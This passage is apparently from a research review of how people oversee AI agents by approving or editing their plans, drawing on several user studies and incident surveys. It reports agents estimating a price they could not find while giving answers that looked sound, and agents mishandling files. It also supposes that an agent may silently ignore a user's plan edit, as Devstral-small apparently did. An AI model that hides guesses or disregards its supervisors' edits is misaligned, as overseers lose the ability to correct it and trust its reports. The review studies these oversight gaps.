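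This measure also misses the worst case. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, so trust in it counted as justified, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants couldn't have caught this by reading the plan, because the mistake came later, when the assistant carried out a sensible step. When participants could check each action but not edit the plan, 23% of the trips were correct. Across all groups and tasks, 235 of 717 runs with a top-quality plan produced a wrong result. In nearly all of these failures, the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

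Editing did help with the currency exchanges. The original plan put both exchanges in one step, and the software turned each main step into one action, so one exchange never happened. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few participants got a correct result. With the alarms, editing made a good plan worse. The other differences between the two columns of results could be due to chance.

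GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and current models would write and carry out these plans much better. The finding about people may still hold with better models, because supervisors have less reason to look hard for a rare bad plan when nearly every plan is good.

Simply being able to give commands may also raise trust. In *Directability's influence on human-agent trust*, Jiang, Verhagen and colleagues had 12 people play a block-collecting game with a simple agent that wasn't based on a language model. Average trust was 1.95 out of 5 when players couldn't send messages and 3.10 when they could give commands. The agent always obeyed commands, so players may have had good reason to trust it more. He, Demartini and Gadiraju found no such increase in a much larger study.

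### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

A sensible sequence of steps can also lead people to trust the finished result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies based on Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. A plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would have looked right whether the agent found the price or estimated it.

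In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the summaries, so these rates are only roughly comparable. But people who accepted wrong answers often cited the agent's process as their reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

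This suggests showing supervisors the agent's assumptions as well as its plan. The third study tested an interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than people who used the original display.

### Do people read what they approve?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who could edit plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 17 never did, so they left all three flawed plans as they were. Some may have read the plans carefully and missed the faults. One participant admitted they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

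Ten of the 13 participants in He, Kim and colleagues' study preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it. But as they grew tired, they stopped checking intermediate results and accepted output that looked plausible. Their trust in the model's help with editing increased over the same period. They were also explicitly asked to correct plans, and people who just want a task done will probably check less.

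Evidence from ordinary use mostly concerns approval of single actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often people approve actions without reading. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, warns that constant requests make people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. The usual alternative is to have a model review actions, but the user may have little control over that model.

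Approving one plan takes far less attention than approving the 59 actions of a typical coding session. But the supervisor then depends much more on that one reading of the plan, which is easy to skip. In Claude Code, for example, pressing the shortcut for switching modes at the approval prompt approves the plan.

Plan approval therefore works best alongside rules that don't depend on careful reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch agents depends on risk, trust, time and fatigue. It recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. With such a boundary, the agent would have to ask before cancelling a delivery, even if the supervisor had only skimmed the plan for truck 4.

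None of these studies measures how often people approve a plan without reading it. Researchers could measure this by planting an obvious mistake in a few plans, such as a delivery to the wrong town, and counting how many people approve those plans. The faults in *Plan-Then-Execute* were too subtle for this, since a careful reader could easily overlook two exchanges in one step.

### Did the agent follow the edit?

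These studies also didn't check each of the agent's actions against the plan as the user had left it. *Plan-Then-Execute* came closest, because it compared the actions with a correct sequence for the task. That is nearly the same check when the plan is perfect, but if a user has spoiled the plan and the agent still acts correctly, it may have ignored the edit. The alarm results suggest that at least some edits took effect, since success fell when people made the plan worse.

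Without this check, it is unclear why a result improved after an edit. The agent may have followed the new plan, or editing the plan may have helped the user understand the task and give better feedback later. If the result doesn't improve, the edit may have been poor or the agent may have ignored it. These problems need different fixes, because a clearer editor won't help if the agent ignores what people write in it.

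Ratings of control have the same weakness. Cocoa's users saw the output of every step, so they would probably have noticed if the agent had ignored them. A developer who approves a plan and returns an hour later might not notice. If the agent ignored a change in the order of steps, as Devstral-small seems to have done, but still returned a working patch, the developer might well call the agent easy to steer.

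Comparing runs on the original and edited plans, as in the Devstral-small experiment, would show whether the agent followed the edit. To test the feeling of control, researchers could let people edit a plan in a simulation, secretly run the original plan for half of them, and tell them afterwards. If both groups rated their control equally, the ratings would reflect the experience of editing rather than real influence over the agent.
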